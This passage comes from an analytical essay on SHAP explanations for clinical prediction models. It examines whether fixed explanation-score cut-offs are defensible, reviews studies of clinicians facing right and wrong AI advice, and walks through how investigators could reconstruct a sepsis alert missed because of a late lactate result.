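| two columns, either is enough | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 50% |
| two columns, both needed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 33% |

A rule that requires one feature to account for 55 per cent of the total would accept the first version and reject the other two. In the version where either lactate column is enough, low blood pressure becomes the top feature, although neither the patient nor the prediction has changed. A rule that sets a minimum size is no more reliable. With a minimum of 0.30, the version with one lactate column passes because of lactate, the version that needs only one of its two columns passes because of blood pressure, and the version that needs both columns fails.

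Adding the two lactate values together afterwards doesn't undo the split, because the total is 0.30 or 0.40, depending on the version, instead of 0.35. The developers would have to treat the two columns as one feature before calculating the SHAP values. That is easy with an exact duplicate, but hospital records also contain measurements that overlap only partly, such as the latest lactate, the highest in the past day and the change since the previous test. Reasonable people could group these differently and get different shares.

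### Ages in ranges

A feature's SHAP value also depends on how the data represent that feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied models trained on American census data, including one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person in the data, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. Without changing the model or the SHAP software, the researchers then grouped ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median age in their range. Age's SHAP value fell to 0.37 and its rank fell from first to fifth.

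Grouping can make an unusual value look ordinary. An age of 30 may be rare in the reference data while "under 50" is common, so SHAP attributes less of the prediction to age when the range replaces the exact age. When Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on the grouped ages in other experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people.

Hwang and colleagues also worked out how a vendor could exploit this. In their scenario, an auditor can run the model on data supplied by the vendor but does not see how the vendor prepared it. The vendor wants to use age without it appearing important, so it tries many sets of age ranges, calculates the SHAP values for each and keeps the set that ranks age lowest. The researchers automated this search, with 300 trials for each test. They required the SHAP values to reproduce the model's original yes-or-no decision for as many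 people as they did with ranges of equal width. The SHAP values for the chosen ranges reproduced the decision for at least 88 per cent of people, so a check that required 85 per cent would have missed the manipulation.

Race was even easier to hide. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, merging the White and Black categories brought the apparent importance of race close to zero.

A vendor of clinical AI could use the same freedom to pass a cut-off by trying several groupings in private and submitting the one with the highest score. It could also hide a feature that would worry an inspector. If a sepsis model relied on antibiotic orders, as Epic's first version did, the vendor could give each drug its own column, and no single drug might rank high enough for anyone to notice.

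A regulator could prevent much of this by fixing the columns, ranges, units and reference patients before the vendor calculates anything. Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defence, but they recommend that audits cover how developers prepare data, which would require auditors to have the original records as well as the prepared ones. Even then, the cut-off would apply only to that arrangement of the data, and someone would still have to show why outputs that meet the cut-off are safer.

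### Scores for the explanation itself

A score for faithfulness or stability looks like a better basis for a cut-off, because it grades the explanation itself.

The first difficulty with a fixed cut-off is that scores from different models may not be comparable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how well SHAP's ranking of the features matched a ranking by how strongly the model's output responded to each one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random rankings would score 0. SHAP averaged 0.626 across a set of similarly accurate models of California house prices, but 0.290 across a set of models of wine quality. The paper attributes the lower score to the wine data's eleven chemical measurements, which are correlated and therefore harder to rank.

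The housing models scored between 0.58 and 0.66 and the wine models between 0.20 and 0.35. A pass mark of 0.50 would accept every housing model and reject every wine model, so it would only separate one dataset from the other. Laboratory results are often correlated, like the wine data, so a hospital's model could fail for the same reason. Lowering the mark to 0.20 would accept the wine models, but a housing model could then score far below 0.58 and still pass.

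Combining several measures adds the problem of how much weight to give each. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, grades the explanations of a fraud-detection system that processes 50,000 transactions a day. The score has three components:

score = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage measures how much of the variation in the prediction is accounted for by the eight largest SHAP features. Agreement compares SHAP's ranking of the features with LIME's. Stability measures how similar the explanations for comparable transactions stay from week to week. An ordinary decision needs a score of 0.75, and a transaction above $10,000 needs 0.90. Compliance staff, lawyers, technical staff and business managers chose these thresholds during four weeks of consultation.

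Suppose an explanation scores 0.95 for coverage, 0.30 for agreement and 0.95 for stability. Whether it passes at 0.75 depends on the weights:

| Weights for coverage, agreement and stability | Score | Result at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.755 | pass |
| 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 0.716 | fail |
| one third each | 0.733 | fail |

The second row changes each of Pathak's weights by only a fifth. Pathak reports that changes of this size altered the proportion of failing decisions by less than 0.02. But at 50,000 decisions a day, 0.02 is 1,000 decisions, and the proportion would not change at all if as many decisions switched from passing to failing as from failing to passing.

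The pass in the first row also conflicts with Pathak's stated purpose for the score. The paper describes low agreement between SHAP and LIME as a failure however good the rest of the explanation is, and it mentions a separate agreement threshold of 0.7. The formula does not use that threshold, so high coverage can offset a contradiction between the two methods. A decision also counts as explained if any available method reaches the pass mark, so installing more explanation methods could improve a company's result but never worsen it.

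An explanation can get a perfect score without answering a doctor's main question, which is whether the alert would still fire if one sign were discounted. The original two-input model and the second model with the same SHAP chart would both score 1.00 for the patient with both signs. In both, eight features are more than enough to cover the two inputs, SHAP and LIME rank lactate first, and the explanation stays the same each week as long as the model does. But discounting the low blood pressure would stop the alert only in the original model.

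Pathak offers one case study as evidence that the score is worth tracking. Over a year, the proportion of decisions below the pass mark rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while the model's accuracy stayed the same, and at the end auditors asked about a decision that the company could not adequately explain. Pathak argues that the trend made the failure predictable six months earlier. But a rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks is about 0.0024 a week, not the 0.008 the paper reports, and 0.23 is still below the limit of 0.25 that the system had supposedly breached. Pathak, who has filed a provisional patent application covering the score, says future work should set the weights using real audit results and investigate whether companies could raise their scores without explaining anything better.

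### Withholding the prediction

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should give no prediction when it cannot explain it well enough. Its system, REX, applies the kind of cut-off under debate. REX calculates a SHAP explanation for each case and estimates its quality. If the estimate is below a threshold, the user sees neither the prediction nor the explanation, and a person decides without them.

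REX learns what a good explanation looks like from labelled examples. In the main tests, an explanation counted as good only if it was outside both the least faithful 10 per cent and the least stable 10 per cent, and gave suitable weight to the features that mattered for the task. For the two medical datasets, the researchers took those features from clinical guidelines. They chose the 10 per cent cut-offs themselves, and because these were relative to the other explanations, some had to count as bad however good the whole set was.

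REX scored a good explanation above a bad one 77 per cent of the time on data about whether a sleeper was awake, and 67 per cent of the time on synthetic breast-cancer records. On the sleep data, a cut-off on faithfulness alone was right 67 per cent of the time and one on stability alone 57 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Stradiotti and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence in its prediction indicated a good explanation. On the sleep data it did so only 24 per cent of the time, so the model's most confident predictions tended to have the worse explanations. A hospital that already withholds uncertain predictions would not catch these poor explanations.

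The researchers then asked people who follow football to rate explanations of a model that estimates a shot's chance of becoming a goal. After discarding careless participants and explanations on which people disagreed, they found that REX ranked a good explanation above a bad one 64 per cent of the time. That was better than any alternative they tested, but it would be a weak basis for withholding a sepsis warning. The raters were also judging whether an explanation seemed right to them, and people can agree with a false explanation.

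Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold either by how many cases staff have time to handle without the model, or so that the proportion of cases rejected matches the proportion with bad explanations in the training data. Both are sensible ways to run the system, but neither is based on what happens to the people affected. Under the first, a busy ward would have to set a low threshold and a quiet ward could set a high one, even if their patients were equally ill. The study also did not test whether people made better decisions once REX had removed the poor explanations.

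### Scores and the people who use them

If a quality score is a good proxy for usefulness, explanations with higher scores should help people more. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested part of this with eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they simulate a feature's absence. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on datasets about fraud, credit, income and risk in pregnancy. They saw the model's score with or without an explanation, decided whether the case was a risk, and said how confident they were. When there was an explanation, they also said whether it was clear. All eight versions used the same screen layout, so only the values differed.

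None of the versions reliably improved accuracy over showing no explanation, but several increased participants' confidence. With the version that fills in absent features using similar cases, the odds that a participant reported a higher level of confidence were 58 per cent greater. The model's errors did affect accuracy, and participants were wrong more often the further its score was from the truth.

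The versions with the best quality scores were not the ones people found clearest. One common test of faithfulness starts with an empty case, adds the features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's certainty rises. The top version on this test scored 0.95, but the odds that participants called its explanations clear were about a third lower than average. The version that participants found clearest scored 0.75, tied for the lowest of the eight. Across individual cases, higher quality scores were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which many designers assume are easier to read, were associated with lower confidence.

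These results count against using such scores as a substitute for testing explanations with people, which is also the paper's conclusion. They are weaker evidence about hospitals, where trials with clinicians matter more, because only one of the five datasets was medical and the participants were working through test cases. The study also compared the quality scores with clarity and confidence rather than with correct decisions. A clear explanation isn't necessarily useful, and lowering someone's confidence is useful when their answer is wrong.

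### The comparison with clinical cut-offs

Supporters of a threshold can reply that medicine already relies on cut-offs set by convention. Doctors diagnose diabetes when HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, reaches 6.5 per cent. Moving from 6.4 to 6.5 does not make a person ill, and a committee could have chosen a slightly higher or lower number. But a shared cut-off lets doctors treat similar patients alike and lets researchers compare results. Supporters could argue that a minimum of 0.30 or 0.80 for explanations is no more arbitrary than the diabetes cut-off, and that waiting for a perfect number would leave hospitals without a standard.

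As the reply says, a cut-off need not mark a natural boundary. But the exact position of the HbA1c cut-off matters less than the fact that higher values go with more harm. Damage to the retina becomes more common from around that level, which is one reason experts chose it. Outcomes can also show that a cut-off is in the wrong place. In 2017, American guidelines lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, partly because a large trial had found fewer deaths and heart problems among patients treated to a lower target.

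Nobody has shown a similar relationship for SHAP cut-offs. Doctors who see the chart are not known to treat a patient whose largest SHAP value is 0.35 more safely than one whose largest value is 0.20. Without that evidence, experts would have no way to settle whether the minimum should be 0.20 or 0.40.

Conventional cut-offs also change how people behave, even when nobody enforces them. Researchers often call a model good or excellent when its AUC reaches 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, point out that these labels have no scientific basis and are inconsistent. One paper they quote describes an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7 as poor, and another describes it as acceptable. They collected 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers and found too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too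 few just below. A chart of these values should form a smooth curve if researchers simply reported what they found.

White and colleagues think that some researchers reanalyse their data until the result passes a threshold, or report only the best of several models. Researchers can also try different random splits of the data or use a blood test taken after the outcome as a predictor. The pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impressive results, so editors' preferences are less likely to explain it. A compulsory SHAP cut-off would create a stronger incentive to inflate scores, because a vendor that missed it could not sell the product. Inflated AUCs tend to come to light when someone else compares the predictions with what happened to patients, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's model, but there is no such outcome to check an explanation score against.

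### Adjustable limits and uncertain results

A threshold can still be better or worse designed. Bellibatlu and colleagues let users adjust every limit in RISED, their set of tests for models that hospitals have not yet deployed, and they show how much the result depends on the limit chosen. In one of their models, small changes to the inputs reversed 6.4 per cent of decisions on average, so it fails at the default limit of 5 per cent but would pass at 7.5 per cent.

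For several tests, RISED also calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows how much a result might vary with a different sample of patients. The model passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is "inconclusive" and the developers need more patients. For example, the difference in AUC between the best and worst patient groups should be no more than 0.05. In one test the difference was 0.059, with an interval from 0.042 to 0.066, so the result was inconclusive. In another, on hospital stays of patients with diabetes, the difference was 0.262, with an interval from 0.110 to 0.346, so the model failed.

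This rule would remove some false precision from a SHAP cut-off. The software calculated the lactate value of 0.295 using 100 reference patients on the general ward. If the hospital drew another 100 at random from similar patients, the value would usually fall between about 0.265 and 0.325. A minimum of 0.30 lies inside that range, so the result for this patient is inconclusive. Under the simple rule, the patient's output would pass or fail depending on which 100 reference patients the software used.

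The rule cannot help if the test measures the wrong thing. RISED's SHAP test checks whether the model's three leading features also lead for most individual patients. Models passed it on all seven datasets, six of them from real people. One was the diabetes data, where the model had an AUC of only 0.636 and ranked patients far worse in some groups than in others. Another was a national telephone survey in which moving the risk threshold could change the classification of 64 per cent of people. A hospital that relied on the SHAP test alone would have accepted every model, although the test was never meant to detect those faults and Bellibatlu and colleagues use other tests for them.

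### Evidence that would justify a number

For a cut-off to be defensible, two independent teams would first have to get the same result when calculating the explanation. The standard would have to specify the columns, units, reference patients and method for removing a feature. Otherwise, the score might change only because the settings did.

Researchers would then need a large set of real cases in which they knew the explanation score, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. They could check whether clinicians accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice more often when the score was low. They would have to compare patients with similar predicted risks, because the SHAP values in the two-input model are larger when the predicted risk is higher. Otherwise, a cut-off could appear to work only because it picked out sicker patients.

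The cut-off would also have to work better than simpler ways of withholding outputs, such as raising the alert threshold. Suppose a model produces 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are right. An explanation cut-off that removes 300 alerts, including 30 right ones, spares staff 270 false alarms. If raising the alert threshold removed the same number but lost only 25 right ones, it would be the better method. Where the explanation cut-off did better, the hospital would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one patient, much as doctors do when they set a threshold for a blood test.

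A randomised trial could settle whether the rule helps in practice. Researchers would randomly assign wards to see either every output or only those that passed, then compare deaths, delays in treatment and unnecessary treatment. They would have to repeat the comparison in other hospitals, and again after vendors had learned the pass mark and had time to design for it.

None of the works that propose these scores has evidence of this kind. Bellibatlu and colleagues plan to calibrate their limits on records of about 425,000 emergency department stays, and say that hospital teams must test the framework in practice before anyone treats it as a regulatory tool. Pathak plans to set weights from audit results. This would show which explanations satisfy auditors, but those may not be the ones that protect patients.

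Limits used only to check the calculation need much less evidence. If the software runs twice on the patient with both signs, using the same model and reference patient, it should give lactate 0.35 both times, or close to it if the method uses random sampling. A second result of 0.10 would mean something was broken, and so would values that did not add up to 0.60. Developers can work out how much variation sampling should cause and set the limit from that, much as the ImmunoScore's makers set limits for reproducibility. The explanation for the patient with the mistyped lactate would also pass, because the software would return the same 0.35 every time.

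## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

A clinician who accepts every output will do well whenever the model is right, so the hardest test of an explanation is whether it helps clinicians catch wrong outputs. Many studies measure something easier, such as whether clinicians like the display.

### Liking, trust, reliance and accuracy

A clinician can like an explanation, trust the model more because of it, move closer to the model's answer, or get the diagnosis right, and any of these can happen without the others. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues define trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that the model will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as a behaviour, the extent to which the model changes a person's answer. Reliance is appropriate if the person relies on the model when its estimate is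 better than their own and not when it is worse.

A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 if the person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its answer. Suppose a doctor puts the risk for a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure at 0.30, knowing that the pressure has been low for years. The two-input model gives 0.65, and after looking at the SHAP chart the doctor settles on 0.51. The doctor has moved 0.21 of the 0.35 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.6. But if only 25 per cent of such patients deteriorate, as in the earlier example, the doctor's revised estimate is less accurate than the first.

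Sujeong Hur and colleagues used this measure in a 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a model's advice. The average weight of advice was 0.50 when they saw the result alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with the chart and a written clinical explanation. Trust and satisfaction rose in the same order. Both explanations made doctors follow the model more, but weight of advice doesn't measure whether they were right to do so.

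Surveys provide even less evidence about errors. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heartbeats "increases trust". But greater trust may not be a good thing. In a thesis by Orlowska, clinicians reviewed predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, and rated SHAP the easiest explanation to understand. They accepted the predictions 86 per cent of the time, although only half were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted about 72 per cent of the wrong ones.

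*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

### Deliberately biased advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the best-known test of how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice, which *JAMA* published in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They saw two cases without AI, three with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia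 as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model.

Without AI, participants were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Advice | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
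|---|---|---|
| ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which rules out a full recovery but not a modest benefit.

The heatmaps for the model biased by age did highlight areas unrelated to the lungs, such as low-density bone. To detect the bias from this, a clinician had to recognise low-density bone as a sign of age and work out that the model was using age as a shortcut. A SHAP chart for a model of hospital records would be much easier to read, because it would print "age" beside a bar. But clinicians might not object to seeing age there, since pneumonia is more common in old people. The biased model's fault was giving age far too much weight, and clinicians have no standard for how long the bar should be.

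The participants were also answering an online survey, with no patient in front of them and no chance to order another test.

### Results with right and wrong advice

In a later trial, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of explanation. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI, and for every participant the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a large language model.

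| Explanation | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In the table, the explanations that help most when the AI is right also do the most damage when it is wrong. Written reasons still have the best average because the AI was right in ten of the twelve cases. Compared with no explanation, they add 4.8 points on those ten cases and subtract 6.5 on the other two, for an average gain of 2.9 points. Written reasons make people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it is right, so the average in the last column doesn't show that they help people judge its advice.

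The average also gives every mistake the same weight. In this example, the written reasons lead to about 3.7 extra gains for every extra loss. They therefore do more harm than good if following a wrong output causes more than about 3.7 times as much harm as following a right one prevents.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI's prediction alone added 25.8 percentage points and written reasons added 17.7, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any type of explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

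I'd be cautious about that conclusion.

Physicians who are right about one time in nine can't become much less accurate, and a physician who replaces their own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer gets the same score. A stronger test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's mistake. One clear benefit of the written reasons was that physicians who saw them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

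Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured the effect of explanations on performance. Five of those found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong. These counts give small and large studies equal weight, and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

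Averages can also hide large differences in how clinicians react to the same explanation. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of earlier scans the model had matched to the image. The last improvement could easily be chance. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97 to 69. Some participants did worse with explanations than without, and neither their age, experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would. Confidence still rose slightly. Because there were only ten participants and all of them saw the explanations last, the study provides little evidence about the average effect.

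### Studies in which explanations improved accuracy

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short history. A control group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the brief answer.

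The figures reported by Spitzer and colleagues give little support to their view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0 and 30.6 per cent of the time with the brief answer. The step-by-step advice was also more accurate to begin with, at 80 per cent against 75 per cent for the brief answer, because asking the model to reason changed some of its answers.

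The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, though this excluded many of the cases where advice could make a difference. The reasoning may well have helped radiologists accept good advice. The list of five diagnoses was clearly worse, since radiologists followed its first suggestion at least 63 per cent of the time when that suggestion was wrong.

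Other positive results have a similar gap. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so anything that made clinicians agree more would have raised their accuracy. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes an experiment in which radiologists with heatmaps made more accurate diagnoses overall but overruled the model's mistakes less often.

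*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a clinician study that comes closer to the evidence supporters of a threshold need. The study varied whether the advice was correct, and participants who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But as the melanoma figures show, a combined score can rise even if people reject fewer incorrect recommendations, so acceptance of correct advice and rejection of incorrect advice need separate results.

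The type of explanation may matter too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several, explanations based on similar cases or recognisable medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the AI. Explanations that attribute the output to parts of the input, as SHAP does, more often improved only the opinions. Jackson and colleagues also mention a study in which explanations helped experts, but not non-experts, when the AI was uncertain. If other studies found the same, hospitals could show specialists explanations for uncertain outputs instead of requiring one for every score.

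### Better explanations and better decisions

None of these experiments tested a SHAP cut-off, but two compared good explanations with poor ones, which is close to the distinction a threshold would make.

In the skin study, three dermatologists graded each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and for how much it helped with the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues counted an explanation as good if it averaged at least 3 on both. When the AI was right, members of the public gained more from written reasons than from heatmaps, especially when the explanations were poor. For physicians, written reasons were the least helpful type of explanation, whether good or poor. The dermatologists agreed with one another only moderately, so the grades were rather rough.

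The radiologists paid even less attention to the quality of the explanations. When the step-by-step advice reached the right diagnosis, they followed it 90.8 per cent of the time if its reasoning was correct and 94.0 per cent if its reasoning contained errors. A rule that withheld the faulty explanations would have removed advice that was leading radiologists to the right diagnosis.

*Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 62 studies, reports that clinicians' trust was 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies with strong predictions and a faithfulness score of at least 0.85 than in studies that had not measured their explanations. That comparison doesn't show how clinicians respond to explanations scoring 0.80, and higher trust is useful only if the model is reliable. In the audit with fraud analysts, higher quality scores were not associated with greater clarity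 or confidence.

### Charts that the treating doctor cannot use

An explanation can accurately reflect how a model works and still be useless to a clinician. Researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy while working on a tool to detect cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and fat, in people with lung cancer. The tool would look for early signs in scans that show both the body's structure and how much sugar its tissues take up. The researchers showed each clinician a SHAP chart for an imaginary patient and asked whether they could use it to notice that something was wrong.

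Seven of the 13 clinicians had said that an explanation was essential, and four that it would be nice to have. But most, including the cancer and palliative care doctors who see the patients, did not know the features on the chart well enough to use them. Only a minority, nuclear medicine specialists who read such scans, could use them meaningfully. One clinician had wanted an explanation to check whether someone had entered the wrong weight. That is a sensible use of SHAP, but it works only if the chart contains measurements the doctor recognises.

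A hospital could ask a nuclear medicine specialist to review each chart. That would take time and move part of the decision to someone who may never have met the patient. The interviews covered only one unfinished tool and one imaginary patient, so they can't show how common the problem is. The problem should be smaller for a sepsis model that uses blood pressure and lactate.

Clinicians may know the measurements in a SHAP chart and still not understand the chart. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 15 German heart specialists and other staff, who looked at a prediction based on seven clinical measurements. Most preferred SHAP to the two alternatives because they found its graphics intuitive, although one of them did not know what a SHAP value was. They also valued counterfactual explanations, which, unlike SHAP values, show what would have to change for the model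 to give a different result. The interviews covered opinions on a single case and did not test whether anyone could spot a wrong prediction.

*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) tested whether 15 nurses and 15 doctors or other prescribers could understand the SHAP values, with eight assessments each. Clinicians need to understand the values to catch an error with them, but they can read every one correctly and still accept a wrong score.

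### Agreement, overrides and time

Most features in a clinical model are included because they relate to the disease, so even a wrong prediction usually comes with plausible reasons. A doctor who sees "high lactate, low blood pressure" beside a sepsis alert may treat the list as additional evidence, although it only restates inputs the model used to produce the alert. Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasons can also change what people see. If the text mentions an irregular border, a reader may look for one and find it in an ambiguous mole.

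Explanations are supposed to expose errors by showing doctors when a factor behind the advice clashes with what they know. Jackson and colleagues found some evidence of this in studies where explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. But a model can also be right for a reason that looks odd, and the doctor may then reject good advice.

Whether it helps to override alerts with odd-looking SHAP charts depends on how often the charts look odd for wrong alerts and for right ones. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 alerts are right and 20 are wrong, and the chart looks odd to the doctor for 10 of the wrong alerts and 16 of the right ones. Odd charts are then two and a half times as common among the wrong alerts, but a doctor who overrode every alert with an odd chart would still reject 16 right ones to catch 10 errors. The overrides would remove more wrong alerts than right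 ones only if odd charts were more than four times as common among the wrong alerts, and that threshold rises as the share of right alerts rises. It would be safer to treat an odd chart as a reason to repeat the lactate test or examine the patient again, which in this example would mean 26 checks for a chance to find 10 errors.

Checking AI advice takes time, which clinicians often don't have. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that staff sometimes relied too much on the AI when explanations were very reassuring or when they were under time pressure. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research in which explanations helped with ambiguous cases and supported less experienced staff, but took extra effort and could encourage confirmation bias. A health professional quoted in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*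 feared that novices would follow whatever was on the screen without asking whether it suited the patient.

Whether clinicians form a view before seeing the AI's advice may matter as much as the explanation. Xu and colleagues had some participants commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But among physicians with written reasons, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians decide first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research with the opposite implication, in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a view but made little difference afterwards.

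A hospital can't always choose whether the doctor forms an opinion before seeing the model's output. A doctor who runs the Sepsis ImmunoScore already suspects sepsis and can compare that opinion with the score. A model that checks every patient each hour may send its alert, with its list of reasons, before any doctor has looked at the patient.

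## Whether explanations let investigators reconstruct an adverse outcome

When a clinician doesn't catch a wrong AI output and the patient is harmed, the hospital's safety team, a national investigator or, after some deaths in England and Wales, a coroner may investigate what happened. *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), a briefing for healthcare providers by the British law firm Weightmans, lists questions a coroner might ask, including what part the AI played in the patient's care, how much human oversight the hospital expected, and whether anyone had already raised concerns about the system.

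Most of what an investigation needs to know about the software falls under five questions, and SHAP bears on only two of them.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | What SHAP adds |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system receive and return? | logs of inputs and outputs, with times | nothing, because SHAP starts from the inputs the model received |
| Why did the model return that output? | running the model again with changed inputs | a division of the output among the features |
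| What did the clinician see and do? | the stored screen, access logs, notes, interviews | nothing, though a SHAP chart may have been on the screen |
| Would a different output have changed what happened to the patient? | medical evidence, and how staff usually respond to alerts | nothing |
| Was the model defective? | its specification, and tests on many patients | sometimes a lead, such as a feature that doesn't belong |

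SHAP only partly explains why the model returned its output. It doesn't show what change would have produced a different output, which is usually what an investigator needs to know.

Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, argues that people value explanations as evidence that a decision was fair. One kind of evidence is that changing an irrelevant attribute would not have changed the result. A family who suspect that a triage tool ranked their mother lower because of her ethnicity need this evidence, and a ranking of features can't provide it. The other kind is that the person could have got a better result by changing something under their control. This fits Leben's main example, people refused a loan, better than it fits patients, who can't control measurements such as their lactate level.

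### A lactate result that arrives late

Suppose the hospital with the two-input model has lowered its alert line from 0.50 to 0.30. At 14:00 a nurse records low blood pressure and sends blood to the laboratory. The software runs at 14:15, before the lactate result is ready, and fills in "normal", as it does for any missing result. The model returns 0.15 and no alert sounds. At 14:55 the laboratory reports a high lactate, but the software will not run again until the next observations at 18:00. The patient collapses at 17:30.

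The hospital has stored the SHAP values, which are 0 for lactate and 0.10 for low pressure, relative to a patient with neither sign. These values are exact, but they don't show what went wrong, because a patient whose lactate really was normal would have had the same score and the same chart. The explanation would also have met a cut-off for faithfulness or stability.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem that an explanation method can use only the features the model has. If smoking caused a disease and the data contain age and blood pressure but not smoking, the explanation may point to age. The two-input model has no feature for "result pending", so SHAP cannot assign a value to a pending result.

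The input log lists lactate as "normal", with "default" as the source and no time of measurement. Investigators then replay the case by running the same model version on the same stored inputs. The replay returns the original score of 0.15, so they know they have the right model and inputs. They run it again with the true lactate result and get 0.65, more than twice the alert threshold.

### What the replay leaves open

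The score of 0.65 depends on a lactate result that was not available at 14:15. If the software had run again when the result arrived, the alert would have sounded at 14:55. A different rule for missing results might have triggered it 40 minutes sooner. Among the general-ward patients described earlier, half of those with low pressure also have high lactate, so software that treated this patient's lactate as unknown would have averaged 0.15 and 0.65 to get 0.40, which is above the alert threshold. Investigators have to state which of these alternatives they are comparing with what happened.

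Investigators also need to know what the staff knew. If the laboratory phoned the ward at 14:55, a doctor had the most important fact without the model and may have had a reason for waiting. Or nobody may have opened the patient's record all afternoon. Investigators can find out which happened from an access log and an interview, but not from the model.

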